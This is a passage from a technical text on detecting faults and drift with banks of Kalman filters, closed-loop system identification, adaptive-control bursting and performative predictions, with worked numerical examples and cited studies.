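D. T. Magill published the method in 1965. Each filter in the bank is an ordinary Kalman filter, designed as if its own hypothesis were true. At every reading, filter k supplies its prediction error e_k and the variance V_k that it expects the error to have. The likelihood of the reading under hypothesis k is then

L_k = exp(−e_k² / 2V_k) / √(2πV_k)

and Bayes' rule updates the probability of the hypothesis:

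p_k(t) = L_k(t)·p_k(t−1) / Σ_j L_j(t)·p_j(t−1)

The sum in the denominator is the average likelihood over all hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. A hypothesis gains probability when its likelihood is above that average.

Suppose "unchanged" predicts 0, "changed" predicts 1, the noise variance is 1 and the operator gives a change a prior probability of 1 percent. With two hypotheses it is easiest to follow the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "changed" divided by that of "unchanged". A reading z adds

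z²/2 − (z − 1)²/2 = z − ½

After a change, readings average 1, so the log-odds rise by 0.5 per reading on average. They start at ln(0.01/0.99), or −4.6, so they reach even odds after about 9 readings and 99 percent after about 18. Single runs vary a good deal, because the log-odds have a standard deviation of 3 after 9 readings.

Sallberg (2007), in *Sampled-Data Kalman Filtering and Multiple Model Adaptive Estimation for Infinite-Dimensional Continuous-Time Systems*, credits a group led by Athans with the first practical use of the method, in 1977. The group tested it on the F-8C aircraft, which turned out not to need an adaptive controller, so the test did not show what the method could do.

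### Probability floors

Magill's formula assumes that one hypothesis has been true all along. It therefore works badly for a monitor, where a hypothesis can be false for months and then become true. Starting from even odds, 92 uneventful readings lower the log-odds to about −46, which makes the probability of a change 1 in 10²⁰. If the change then happens, the bank needs about 92 more readings just to return to even odds, and after a quiet day it would need another day.

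The simplest remedy is to set a minimum value for every probability. *An MMAE Failure Detection System for the F-16* (Eide and Maybeck, 1996) uses 0.001. With that minimum, the log-odds in the example never fall below −6.9, so recovery takes about 14 readings however long the quiet period lasted.

With two hypotheses, a bank with a floor is equivalent to a CUSUM. The floor acts as the reset to zero, and declaring a change at 99 percent corresponds to a threshold of 6.9 + 4.6 = 11.5. The CUSUM guarantee therefore applies, so if the noise is independent and bell-shaped, false declarations are on average at least 98,900 readings apart, or about two and three-quarter hours at ten readings a second. The share of declarations that are right depends on how often real changes occur compared with how often false declarations do, so it need not be 99 percent.

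### The interacting multiple model algorithm

A more principled remedy is to include the possibility of change in the model. Let π_ij be the probability that hypothesis i gives way to hypothesis j between one reading and the next. An exact calculation must then consider every possible history, meaning every sequence of hypotheses over the readings so far. With four hypotheses, there are over a million histories after ten readings. Each needs its own filter, because a filter's current estimate depends on which hypotheses held earlier.

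The *interacting multiple model* algorithm (Blom and Bar-Shalom, 1988) avoids this growth by merging the histories at every step, so four hypotheses need only four filters. *Fault Detection and Identification* (Khan, Williams and colleagues, 2018) describes the algorithm in five steps. The last column of the table applies them to the motor, where measurement noise hides the true speed x. The "unchanged" hypothesis has a probability of 0.98 and a speed estimate of 120, and the "worn" hypothesis has a probability of 0.02 and a speed estimate of 117. Both estimates have a variance of 0.25, and the switching probability is 0.01 in each direction.

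| Step | Calculation | Result for "worn" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Allow for switching | q_j = Σ_i π_ij·p_i and w_ij = π_ij·p_i / q_j | Probability rises from 0.020 to 0.030, a third of it from "unchanged" |
| 2. Mix the starting points | start_j = Σ_i w_ij·x̂_i | Starts from 118.0 instead of 117 |
| 3. Run each filter once | new x̂_j, and likelihood L_j | Say the reading is 8 times as likely as under "unchanged" |
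| 4. Update the probabilities | p_j = L_j·q_j / Σ L·q | Probability rises to 0.20 |
| 5. Combine the estimates | x̂ = Σ_j p_j·x̂_j | Contributes a fifth of the overall estimate |

Step 2 also mixes the variances and adds a term for the difference between the estimates. The "worn" filter therefore starts its step with a variance of 2.24 instead of 0.25, which lets it correct its estimate quickly if the bearings have only just worn.

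Step 1 solves the problem of the long quiet period because q_j can never fall below the switching probability. In the example with predictions of 0 and 1, if the readings fall exactly at their averages, a switching probability of 0.001 returns the bank to even odds about 11 readings after a change, and 0.01 does so after 7. However, the same step limits how high the bank's probabilities can rise. At 0.01, the probability of a lasting change settles at about 98.5 percent, so an alarm set at 99 percent would go off only if a run of readings happened to favor the change more strongly than average.

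Engineers often treat switching probabilities as tuning constants. Khan and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated robot with a bank of four hypotheses for punctured wheels, and gave each hypothesis a 3 percent chance of switching to another at every update. At 100 updates a second, this implies that the wheels change condition about three times a second and that punctured wheels can reinflate. Using a realistic probability adds little delay. If an operator expects one change a month and takes ten readings a second, the switching probability is 4 in 100 million, and the bank in the example still returns to even odds after about 31 readings.

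### When no candidate is true

The probabilities in a bank of hypotheses add up to one even if none of the hypotheses is true, so the bank can assign near certainty to a wrong one. Suppose the real shift is 0.4, but the bank contains only 0 ("unchanged") and 1 ("changed"). The log-odds of "changed" then fall by 0.1 per reading, and after 92 readings from even odds the bank gives "unchanged" a probability of 99.99 percent. If the real shift were 0.6, the bank would give "changed" that probability after the same number of readings.

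Hassani, Pascoal and colleagues, in *Multiple Model Adaptive Estimation for Open Loop Unstable Plants*, prove which candidate wins. Let W_k be the average squared error that filter k really makes, as opposed to the variance V_k it expects. For a single output, define

Γ_k = ½·ln V_k + W_k / (2V_k)

Apart from a constant, this is the average of −ln L_k, so a small Γ_k means that the readings were likely under the filter's model. If the errors have settled into a steady statistical pattern, the probability of the candidate with the smallest Γ_k goes to one. As printed, the theorem also covers ties, but it needs a strict inequality because the probabilities of two equally close candidates never settle. Earlier proofs covered stable plants without a controller, and Hassani and colleagues extend the result to unstable plants stabilized by a controller. According to Sallberg, no one had proved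 a guaranteed rate of convergence as of 2007.

The closest model is therefore the one that best predicts the readings, which may not be the one that best describes the cause. Suppose the real change is a shift of 3, the noise variance is 1, and the bank also includes a noisy-sensor model.

| Candidate | Predicts | V | W | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 1 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Shifted by 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
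| Noisy sensor | 0 | 4 | 10 | 1.9 |

A shift has occurred and the sensor is fine, but the bank ends up giving the highest probability to a noisy sensor. If the two explanations start out equally probable, the odds favor a noisy sensor over "shifted by 1" by 99 to 1 after only about eight readings.

The model that the bank selects as closest may not have the parameter value nearest the true one. Hassani and colleagues simulated an inverted pendulum on two carts, joined by a spring of unknown stiffness, with five filters for stiffnesses between 0.632 and 2.177 newtons per metre. The bank selects the filter for 0.94 for any true stiffness between 0.797 and 1.118. It would therefore select 0.94 for a spring of 1.11, although the next candidate, 1.27, is nearer. In their simulation the true value was 1.05, and within about two seconds the bank had selected 0.94, which they call "the correct model".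 The boundaries also depend on the controller, because it influences the errors W_k. Retuning the controller could thus change which filter the bank selects while the spring stays the same.

A high probability is evidence only that one candidate predicts better than the others. To find out whether it predicts well enough, an operator has to compare its errors with those expected if its model were correct. Every bank of filters should include this check, which is an ordinary change test applied to the most probable filter. In the table, the noisy-sensor filter's errors average 3 instead of zero, which a few readings would reveal. With the shift of 0.4, the errors of the "unchanged" filter average 0.4, and after about 42 readings that average is 2.6 standard errors from zero.

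The noise can also match none of the candidate models. In the example with predictions of 0 and 1, a single faulty reading of 10 adds 9.5 to the log-odds, which raises the probability of "changed" from its floor of 0.1 percent to 93 percent. Kjellqvist and Rantzer (2022), in *Minimax Adaptive Estimation for Finite Sets of Linear Systems*, propose an estimator that assumes no noise distribution. It calculates how large the disturbances would have to be for each model to explain the readings, and chooses the output estimate with the smallest worst-case error relative to those disturbances. They suggest running it beside an ordinary bank, since a large gap in worst-case performance between the two suggests that the bank is sensitive to errors in its noise model. The estimator protects the prediction but does not identify the fault.

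### Thirteen filters for an F-16

The most detailed experiments come from the US Air Force Institute of Technology. In *Sensor/Actuator Failure Detection in the Vista F-16 by Multiple Model Adaptive Estimation*, Menke and Maybeck (1995) simulated an F-16 at 20,000 feet and 0.4 times the speed of sound. Their bank of filters had one for the healthy aircraft, five for failed control surfaces and seven for failed sensors. The failures are all in the aircraft or its sensors, so the experiments bear on concept drift and sensor faults, not on parameter drift.

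The bank identified complete failures easily. It recognised a failed left stabilator (a movable tail surface) in about 0.2 seconds and a failed angle-of-attack sensor in 0.1 seconds. In over 2,000 runs with single failures, it picked the wrong component once, attributing a rudder failure to the yaw-rate sensor, which measures how fast the nose swings sideways. These two failures look alike until other surfaces turn the aircraft, because the sensor shows little or no swing in either case.

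Partial failures were harder to identify. When the rudder lost half its effectiveness, the probability split between "healthy" and "rudder failed". Menke and Maybeck count this as a success because blending the two models describes a half-working rudder. But under the closest-model theorem, the split can last only if both models are almost equally close to the true system. When a sensor's noise variance rose two- to tenfold, detection was generally poor and sometimes took three seconds or more.

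To get these results, the engineers had to correct the textbook method in several places. They set a floor of 0.001 on each filter's probability, so with thirteen filters the highest probability any one could reach was 0.988. They also dropped the factor 1/√(2πV_k) from the likelihood. When all filters predict about equally well, that factor raises the probability of those with the smallest expected variance. Here those were the filters for failed sensors, so the factor caused false alarms, an effect Menke and Maybeck call "beta dominance".

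Their claim that the factor carries no useful information is true only for some banks. Only this factor in the formula penalises a vague hypothesis. Without it, a noisy-sensor filter with V = 4 would beat a correct "unchanged" filter with V = 1 on healthy data. It would gain 0.375 in log-odds per reading and pass 99 percent probability after about 12 readings. An operator should keep the factor in any bank where the hypotheses differ in how much noise they expect.

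Twelve components give 66 pairs, so a bank covering the healthy aircraft and every single and double failure would need 79 filters. Menke and Maybeck run 13 at a time instead. When the probability of one failure has stayed above 0.9 for ten samples, the program loads a new bank in which every filter assumes that failure, except one for the healthy aircraft that allows the program to reverse a mistaken diagnosis. Waiting for ten samples also protects against single bad readings. In one run, a flaperon (a movable surface on the wing) failed at 3.0 seconds and the program changed banks at 3.6. A stabilator failed at 6.0, and the program detected this within 0.2 seconds with the new bank. When the same two failures came 0.1 seconds apart, however, the program missed the flaperon failure.

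All of this took place in a simulation with linear equations, where for every complete failure one of the 13 filters was essentially correct. Eide and Maybeck then tested the bank in a full nonlinear simulation of the aircraft, where none of the filters was correct even approximately. The original filters raised too many false alarms and missed too many failures to be usable. The remedy was *pseudonoise*, which means setting the filters' assumed noise level above the actual level so that they tolerate errors in their own equations. After tuning, the bank identified all twelve single failures without false alarms in ten runs of each.

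Menke and Maybeck had warned against adding a lot of pseudonoise, because it hides the differences between good and bad models. Both findings make sense. When the bank contains a correct candidate, extra noise only makes it harder to distinguish from the others. When no candidate is correct, a healthy aircraft can resemble a failure model more closely than it resembles the simplified healthy model, and some extra noise prevents that false alarm. The added noise also slowed detection. The tuning worked only near the conditions for which the engineers had designed it, a region about 0.03 Mach wide and 3,000 feet high, and false alarms returned outside it.

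### Estimating the size of a fault

The F-16 filters model a failed control surface as having no effect. A surface jammed at an angle keeps pushing the aircraft to one side, so none of the filters fits it, and covering every possible angle would take many more. Rupp, Ducard and colleagues instead combine a filter bank with parameter estimation. Each fault has its own extended Kalman filter, which estimates the unknown angle as an additional state, while the bank determines which surface has failed.

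In their simulation of an aircraft with two ailerons (the surfaces that make it roll), the second aileron jammed at 4.5 seconds, and the bank of filters identified it about 1.5 seconds later. In another run, the failed aileron kept moving back and forth by itself. The bank detected a fault immediately but took about five seconds to settle on which aileron was responsible. Since both ailerons control roll, each filter can probably fit much of the observed motion by adjusting its estimate of its own aileron's angle.

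The flexible hypothesis replaces "shifted by 1" with "shifted by an unknown amount", where the amount has a bell-shaped prior distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A bank with only 0 and 1 would never detect a shift of 0.4. With the flexible hypothesis, a 1 percent prior rises to even odds after about 80 readings on average. If the shift really is 1, the flexible hypothesis needs about 12 readings instead of 9, because at first it spreads its predictions over many possible shifts. These figures assume that the filter's estimate of the amount is still uncertain when the change happens. After a long quiet period the estimate will have settled at zero, and the hypothesis will make the same predictions as "unchanged", unless the engineer adds some random drift to the estimate or restarts it regularly.

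Khan and colleagues found that a bank of models can fail when none of them matches the form of the fault. Their four models covered no puncture and a sudden halving of the radius of the right wheel, the left wheel or both. The bank recognised these sudden punctures almost at once, and faster than a single filter that estimated both radii. But it failed when the left wheel deflated gradually, by 0.1 metres a second, while the better of the two single filters they tried still estimated the radius correctly. Adding a fifth model for this deflation fixed the problem, but only because Khan and colleagues already knew what the fault looked like. They concede that it is impractical to predict exactly how a tyre will puncture, and they chose the single filter for their final design.

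### Probing to separate hypotheses

If two hypotheses predict the same readings, their likelihoods are equal and their odds stay where the operator first set them. Excitation is therefore as important for a bank as for a single filter, but the inputs only have to make the candidates' predictions differ, not reveal every parameter. The F-16 experiments used small oscillating commands to the control surfaces, which the engineers tried to keep too gentle for a pilot to notice. Without such movement, a failed surface hardly affects the readings in level flight.

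In *Optimal Active Fault Detection in Inverter-Based Grids*, Pirani, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2022) calculate the best probing signal instead of choosing one by trial. In an ordinary power grid, a short circuit draws a huge current and is easy to notice. Inverters, the electronic converters that connect solar panels and batteries to a grid, limit their own current, so a fault can look much like a heavy load. The bank has two hypotheses, faulty and fault-free. In a simulated fault, eight readings gave a far more certain result with a small signal added to the inverter's current command than with no probing.

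The calculation relies on an upper limit for the probability of choosing the wrong hypothesis:

P(wrong) ≤ √(p₁p₂)·e^(−φ)

For independent readings with equal noise variance σ² under both hypotheses, φ is Σd²/(8σ²), where d is the difference between their expected readings. The program chooses the signal that maximizes φ without exceeding a set amplitude. Because d is squared, stronger probing sharply reduces the number of readings needed. Starting from even odds, bringing the limit down to 1 percent takes 32 readings if the predictions differ by one standard deviation and 8 if they differ by two.

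The bank identified the true condition within one cycle of the 60-hertz supply, about 17 milliseconds, even when the load differed by 20 percent from the value in its models. However, probing pushes the voltage away from its target, and faster detection requires a larger disturbance. The inverter therefore sends the probing signal only when its current approaches the limit, which can also happen without a fault. The study covers one simulated inverter and only faults that affect all three phases equally, which most real faults do not. As published, its update formula uses the size of the prediction error where Bayes' rule has the squared error divided by twice its variance, so the results rank the hypotheses but are not exact probabilities.

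### A bank for a learned model

The same method can be applied to a learned model. The bank described here, which is not a published design, has four hypotheses: nothing has changed, the model's last layer has shifted, the plant has changed, or a sensor has become biased. The monitor keeps a copy of θ₀, runs it on every recorded input and calculates two differences: the deployed model's output minus the copy's output, and the observed outcome minus the copy's output. For the motor model, whose single layer counts as its last layer, these differences have the following steady-state values without noise.

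| Hypothesis | Deployed model minus copy, at 24 V | Outcome minus copy, at 24 V | Outcome minus copy, at 12 V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| θ₁ rises to 0.91 | +1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| a falls to 0.89 | 0 | −1.09 | −0.55 |
| Speed sensor reads 10.9 too low | 0 | −1.09 | −1.09 |

The first difference reflects parameter drift, and the second reflects changes in the plant and its sensors. If the model is deterministic, the first difference contains no noise, so a single nonzero value is enough to establish drift without calculating probabilities. The bank becomes useful for θ when outputs are random or rounded, or when the operator wants to know what kind of change has occurred. If the monitor recorded only the deployed model's prediction errors, the odds between altered weights and worn bearings would stay at the prior.

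Worn bearings and the biased sensor can't be told apart at 24 volts, where even the speed reading is the same for both, at 109.1. They can be told apart at 12 volts. With the usual noise of 0.6, it takes about 11 readings after the motor has settled to go from even odds to 99 percent confidence in one explanation. Changing the voltage disturbs the motor, whereas probing a copy of the model would not.

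For a neural network, the hypothesis that the last layer has changed needs a filter that estimates the size of the shift, as Rupp and colleagues do for the ailerons, because nobody can list every way a layer might change. The bank could still assign near certainty to this hypothesis when an earlier layer has changed instead. Checking the winning filter's errors would reveal the mistake only if no shift in the last layer could have the same effect on the inputs seen so far.

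### The growth in hypotheses

Larger banks are hard to build mainly because the number of candidates grows so quickly. Testing five values for each of two parameters takes 25 filters, but testing five values for each of ten takes almost ten million. The network with 1,000 hidden units and 10 outputs has 10,000 weights in its last layer. Two filters per weight, one for a fixed increase and one for a fixed decrease, would make 20,000, and covering every pair of such changes would take about 200 million more.

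Finer grids also need more readings to tell neighboring candidates apart, because the rate at which evidence separates two candidates depends on the square of the difference between their predictions. In the example, going from even odds to 99 percent probability takes about 9 readings when distinguishing a shift of 1 from no shift, and about 37 when the shift is 0.5.

A few broad hypotheses, each with a filter that estimates the details, therefore suit a monitor better than a fine grid. For instance, a single hypothesis can cover all the directions between earlier versions of the model. An operator can also add a deliberately vague candidate with a large expected variance, which receives the most weight when none of the specific explanations predicts well. This candidate doesn't identify a cause, but it prevents the bank from favoring a specific one merely because the alternatives were worse.

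## Identification when the model's outputs affect its data

In most working machines, a controller sets the motor's voltage based on the measured speed. The controller often uses a learned model, whose outputs affect the data that a monitor later collects. Engineers call this a *closed loop*. The feedback can hide a change in the plant or make a healthy plant look faulty. If the model keeps learning, the feedback can also cause parameter drift.

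### When a controller hides the plant

Measure the motor's speed and voltage as differences from their usual 120 radians per second and 24 volts. The motor still obeys y(t+1) = a·y + b·u + noise, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. Now let a simple controller take off k volts for every radian per second above the target, so that u = −k·y. Substituting this gives

y(t+1) = (a − bk)·y(t) + noise

The recorded speeds depend on a and b only through a − bk. With k = 1, the pairs (0.9, 0.5) and (1.1, 0.7) both give 0.4, so no amount of data can distinguish them. *System Identification, Lecture 8* (Pelckmans, 2010) describes the whole family of indistinguishable pairs, which in this notation is (a + kγ, b + γ) for any number γ. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) points out that knowing k doesn't help.

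The two motors behave very differently if the controller fails. If the speed is 1 radian per second too high at that moment, the excess falls to 0.35 within a second in the first motor but grows to 2.6 in the second, which is unstable. A monitor that uses data only from the controlled motor could miss a change from one to the other.

For the same reason, recorded predictions identify only θ₁ − kθ₂, but an operator can still query a copy of the model directly. The feedback loop therefore mainly makes concept drift harder to detect.

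### Breaking the tie

One remedy is to change the controller's setting. At k = 0.5, the first motor gives a − 0.5b = 0.65 and the second gives 0.75. It takes about 530 readings at the new setting, or 53 seconds, to go from even odds to 99 percent confidence in the right pair. The weaker control raises the standard deviation of the speed from 0.65 to 0.79. Estimating b from k = 1 and k = 0.9 takes 29 times as many readings as from k = 1 and k = 0.5, so the settings have to be far apart. For plants with several inputs and outputs, Gustavsson and colleagues prove that the number of settings must be at least 1 plus the ratio of inputs to outputs.

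The other remedy is to add a probing signal v to the voltage, making it −k·y + v. The two motors' predictions now differ by 0.2·v. If v switches randomly between +1 and −1 volt, 83 readings are enough for the same confidence, but the standard deviation of the speed rises to 0.85. *A numerical investigation of direct and indirect closed-loop architectures* (Sobolic, Aljanaideh and Bernstein, 2018) describes the same trade-off.

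Sometimes the loop breaks the tie by itself. If the controller reacts one step late, with u(t) = −k·y(t−1), the speed obeys

y(t+1) = a·y(t) − bk·y(t−1) + noise

and an estimator can recover a and bk separately. But this works only if the motor itself has no memory of y(t−1). If it does, with some coefficient c, the data reveal only c − bk. Gustavsson and colleagues show that the data cannot settle this question afterwards, because a more complex plant can produce exactly the same record. The operator has to know the plant's structure from elsewhere.

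### Heating that seems to cool a room

A probing signal makes the parameters identifiable, but a common estimator may still converge to the wrong values. Suppose that one extra kilowatt warms a room by 2 degrees. Let y be the day's average temperature relative to the target, u the heating relative to its usual level and v the effect of the weather, which nobody records:

y = 2u + v

The thermostat takes off k kilowatts for every degree above the target. The occupants also change the heating for reasons unrelated to the weather, which adds r:

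u = −k·y + r

Heating is high on cold days, so the input is correlated with the disturbance. Writing R and W for the variances of r and v, the least-squares slope of y on u is

(2R − kW) / (R + k²W)

With k = 1, the estimated effect of one kilowatt depends on how much the occupants interfere.

| R / W | Estimated effect, in degrees |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.73 |
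| 100 | 1.97 |

In the first row, heating seems to cool the room. That slope is −1/k, which describes the thermostat and has nothing to do with the heater. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10*, gives the same formula for each frequency of a dynamic system. (His slides print a minus sign in the denominator, but their own expression for the input's spectrum requires a plus.)

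More data will not remove this bias. The bias can also change while the plant stays the same, which is a worse problem for a monitor. If R and W are equal and the weather then becomes twice as variable, the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0, although the heater works as before. Doubling the thermostat's k has the same effect. In both cases, an operator tracking this slope would report concept drift in the heater.

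The estimator can avoid this problem by using the order of events. With hourly readings, the thermostat can react only to weather that has already reached the room. If the estimator also models how the weather persists, it can predict the part of the current weather that carries over from earlier hours. The rest is new and therefore unrelated to the heating. The *prediction-error method* chooses the parameters that give the smallest prediction errors. According to Enqvist, its estimates converge to the true values under feedback if the data are informative and the model is flexible enough to describe both the plant and the noise.

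His example is a simulated first-order plant with second-order noise and 10,000 samples. A model with the right plant structure that treated the noise as unpredictable gave a biased answer, while one with the right noise structure was accurate. A crude model with 150 coefficients was also more or less accurate. Basic recursive least squares treats the noise as unpredictable too, so it is unreliable in a feedback loop whenever disturbances last longer than one reading.

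According to Enqvist, the squared bias at each frequency is the product of the noise-to-input ratio, the share of the input's power that comes from feedback, and the squared error of the noise model. The bias can therefore be small if any one of these factors is small. Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, studied how to parameterise the noise model so that the bias disappears.

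### Direct, indirect and joint methods

Identification methods are usually grouped into three approaches, which differ in what the estimator must know. In the table, *reference* means any measured signal that enters the loop from outside, such as the occupants' adjustments or a probing signal.

| Method | What it needs | What it does | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Input and output | Ignores the feedback and fits plant and noise together | A noise model that is too simple causes bias |
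| Indirect | Reference, output and the controller's exact rule | Fits the whole loop, then removes the controller by algebra | An error in the rule becomes an error in the plant |
| Joint | Input and output, usually also the reference | Fits the response of both input and output to the reference | A weak reference gives noisy estimates |

Take the indirect method first. With u = −k·y + r, the motor's loop becomes

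y(t+1) = (a − bk)·y(t) + b·r(t) + noise

Least squares gives 0.4 and 0.5 for the two coefficients, so b is 0.5 and a is 0.4 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the power supply weakens and the controller's real gain falls to 0.8, the first coefficient becomes 0.5. An operator who still believes that k is 1 will then calculate a = 1.0, so the change in the controller will look like a change in the motor. Enqvist names voltage limits and similar departures from the controller's linear rule as a source of such errors.

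The joint method works well for the heated room. Adding one kilowatt to r raises the temperature by 2/3 of a degree and the heating by 1/3 of a kilowatt, because the thermostat reduces the heating by the other 2/3. The ratio of the two effects is 2, which is correct, and it does not depend on the weather's variance or the thermostat's gain. Concept drift monitoring should use this method where a reference can be measured. Economists call the idea instrumental variables. The thermostat does make the estimate less precise. If r and v both have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error after 100 days is 0.3, three times what it would be with the thermostat switched off.

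*Closed-loop identification revisited* (Forssell and Ljung, 1999) presents most of these methods as different parameterisations of one prediction-error method. This explains why the direct method and several indirect ones have the same asymptotic variance, as *Asymptotic Variance Expressions for Closed-Loop Identification* (Gevers, Ljung and Van den Hof, 2000) shows. Only the part of the input that comes from the reference reduces this variance. If a quarter of the input's power comes from the reference and the rest from feedback, the variance is four times what it would be with the same input power and no feedback.

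Enqvist, by contrast, lists higher variance as a drawback of the indirect and joint methods. The two claims can both be right, because the equality holds when the amount of data and the model's complexity both grow without limit, and Gevers and colleagues concede that this limit hides differences between methods. Their result for the direct method also requires a correct noise model, which the other methods don't need.

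### How adaptive controllers drift

An adaptive controller re-estimates its model while using it, so its parameters are both a result of the data and a cause of them. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, reduces the danger to two equations. The plant has a constant push d that the model leaves out:

plant: y(t+1) = a·y + u + d

model: y(t+1) = θ·y + u

The controller sets u = r − θ·y, which would make the output equal the target r if the model were correct. After each reading, the estimator moves θ a little in the direction that reduces the prediction error.

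While y stays constant, a constant push looks just like a larger slope. The estimator therefore settles at

θ = a + d/r

Åström's example has a = 1.5, d = 0.9 and r = 1, so θ goes to 2.4. The output is on target and the prediction errors are zero, so a monitor that relies on either won't detect that the parameter is badly wrong. The shift in θ is the ratio d/r, so even a d of 0.01 shifts θ by 1 when r is also 0.01.

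Lowering the target from 1 to 0.9 makes θ rise slowly to 2.5, an equilibrium that is unstable with Åström's step sizes. The output then alternates above and below the target, and the swings grow by about 4.5 percent at each step. The large swings supply the missing excitation, because a constant push and a steep slope have different effects when y varies. Once the swings exceed about 0.84, the updates lower θ again and the oscillation dies down, after which the drift can start over. Control engineers call such an episode a *burst*.

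Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proves that this can happen with any algorithm that finds the right parameters when the data are exciting and free of noise. For any wrong parameter value, and any limit on the disturbance, however small, there are inputs and a disturbance that lead the algorithm to that value. The proof relies only on inputs so weak that the right and wrong parameters give almost the same output, so a tiny disturbance can make up the difference. When the input becomes strong again, the parameter error has its full effect on the output.

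Uninformative inputs also hide changes in the plant itself, as in the building with two thermometers. Tsakalis calls the estimator "blind" to these changes. The burst comes when the inputs next change direction. Here the plant drifted while the model did not change, whereas in Åström's example the plant never changed.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, found that the equations for the output and parameter errors contain two operators with infinite gain, meaning that their output can be arbitrarily large relative to their input. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, recalls Rohrs and colleagues' counterexample as an attempt to disqualify adaptive control altogether. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described a slow instability that appears as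 a drift and does not occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

According to Espana and Praly (1993), Anderson suggested in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) that bursting under random disturbances results from reference signals that are not persistently exciting.

Åström adds a random mechanism, in which sensor noise enters the parameters through adaptation and makes the controller's coefficients fluctuate. In his simplest case, with coefficient noise of intensity q and ordinary noise of intensity s, the variance of the output is s/(2 − q), which becomes infinite at q = 2. Even at q = 1, the output is more than four standard deviations from its mean about 0.6 percent of the time. This is about a hundred times as often as for a Gaussian distribution, so a monitor whose threshold assumes Gaussian output would give many false alarms.

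### Dead zones, leakage and projection

There are three standard remedies. A *dead zone* stops the updates while the prediction error is below a limit. *Leakage* pulls the parameters a little towards a nominal value at every step. *Projection* keeps the parameters within a set that the engineer believes contains the true values. The table shows the results of applying each to Åström's plant with the target at 0.9 and the true a at 1.5, starting from θ = 1.5.

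| Remedy | θ settles at | Output settles at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5, but unstable | oscillates |
| Dead zone of 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.80 |
| Leakage of 1 percent per step towards 1.5 | 2.32 | 0.99 |
| Projection onto the range 1.0 to 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.20 |

All three prevent the burst here but leave the output off target. The dead zone keeps the parameter estimate correct, but the output is twice as high as it should be. It also ignores any real change whose effect on the output stays below the limit. Leakage nearly restores the output, but it keeps pulling on the estimate when it shouldn't. If d were zero and a rose to 2.0, the estimate would stop at about 1.95.

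Projection depends on a well-chosen set. Tsakalis shows that projection limits the size of bursts but does not prevent them. In the worst case, the peak error is the largest input times the distance from the true parameters to the farthest point of the set, plus the disturbance. The first term stays the same even when the disturbance is almost zero. He also shows that dead zones, which help when the plant is constant, give no comparable guarantee when the plant changes slowly.

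Leakage and projection also limit how far the deployed parameters can move from their evaluated values, θ₀. If the controller has only one or two parameters, an engineer can test it across the whole permitted range before deployment, which is not feasible for a network with a million weights.

### Predictions that change outcomes

A model can affect its data even if it only makes forecasts. Researchers call predictions *performative* when they influence what they predict. Suppose a hospital's model estimates that a patient has a 40 percent risk of a complication, and the forecast prompts a treatment that halves the risk. Among such patients, 20 percent then have the complication. A calibration monitor compares the predicted 40 percent with the observed 20 percent and raises an alarm, although neither the model's weights nor the disease has changed.

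The observed rate at a given forecast is

untreated risk × (1 − share treated × reduction in risk)

so it changes whenever clinicians' habits do. If they treat 20 percent of these patients at first and 80 percent once they have come to trust the model, the observed rate falls from 36 to 24 percent. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the disease becomes twice as severe and everyone receives the treatment, the untreated risk is 80 percent and the observed rate is 40, exactly as forecast. The monitor stays silent through a large concept drift.

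When every patient with this forecast receives the treatment, the hospital has the same problem as the operator with a fixed controller. From the outcomes, it can estimate only the product of the untreated risk and the fraction of that risk that remains after treatment. An observed risk of 20 percent could come from an untreated risk of 40 percent and a treatment that halves it, or from an untreated risk of 60 percent and a treatment that removes two thirds of it.

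Retraining can turn this into a cycle. Suppose the hospital treats patients whose forecast exceeds 30 percent. After retraining on their outcomes, the model forecasts a 20 percent risk for such patients, so the hospital stops treating them. Without treatment, 40 percent of them have the complication, and the next retraining raises the forecast again. The weights keep moving, as in a burst, although the disease hasn't changed.

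Monitoring only untreated patients works if treatment depends on nothing but the forecast and chance, but clinicians often have information that the model lacks. Suppose half of the patients with a forecast risk of 40 percent are frail and have a risk of 50 percent, while the rest have a risk of 30 percent. If clinicians treat all the frail patients, the event rate among the untreated is 30 percent, and a well-calibrated model seems to overestimate risk.

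The monitor can correct for this in two ways, each with its own assumption. If clinicians' choices stay the same over time, it can compare untreated patients with earlier untreated patients instead of with the forecast, so that 30 percent becomes the normal rate. Growing trust in the model would break this assumption. The monitor can also weight each untreated patient by the inverse of the probability of going untreated. If clinicians treat 80 percent of the frail patients and 20 percent of the others, the raw rate among the untreated is 34 percent. Giving the frail a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1.25 recovers the true rate of 40 percent. Weighting requires that the hospital has recorded frailty and that every group includes some untreated patients.

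In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) call such records "context", meaning any information beyond a model's inputs, predictions and true outcomes. They reviewed 94 studies that use context and found that monitoring research as a whole still largely neglects it. They also note that outcomes often arrive late or only for some cases. In a hospital, this leaves more time for treatment habits to change before the monitor can detect the change. Their survey describes the kinds of context people use but does not measure how much any of them improves detection.

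None of this affects the test of the weights, since replaying stored patient records requires no outcomes.

### The price of learning

When a controller both steers a system and learns about it, the two aims may conflict, and engineers call the search for the best compromise *dual control*. In one example, a plant follows y(t+1) = y + b·u + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the controller estimates b as 0.5 with a standard error of 0.5. The output is 1.2 above its target.

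| Action u | Expected squared deviation at the next step, without noise | Standard error of b afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.44 | 0.50 |
| −1.2 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| −2.4 | 1.44 | 0.22 |

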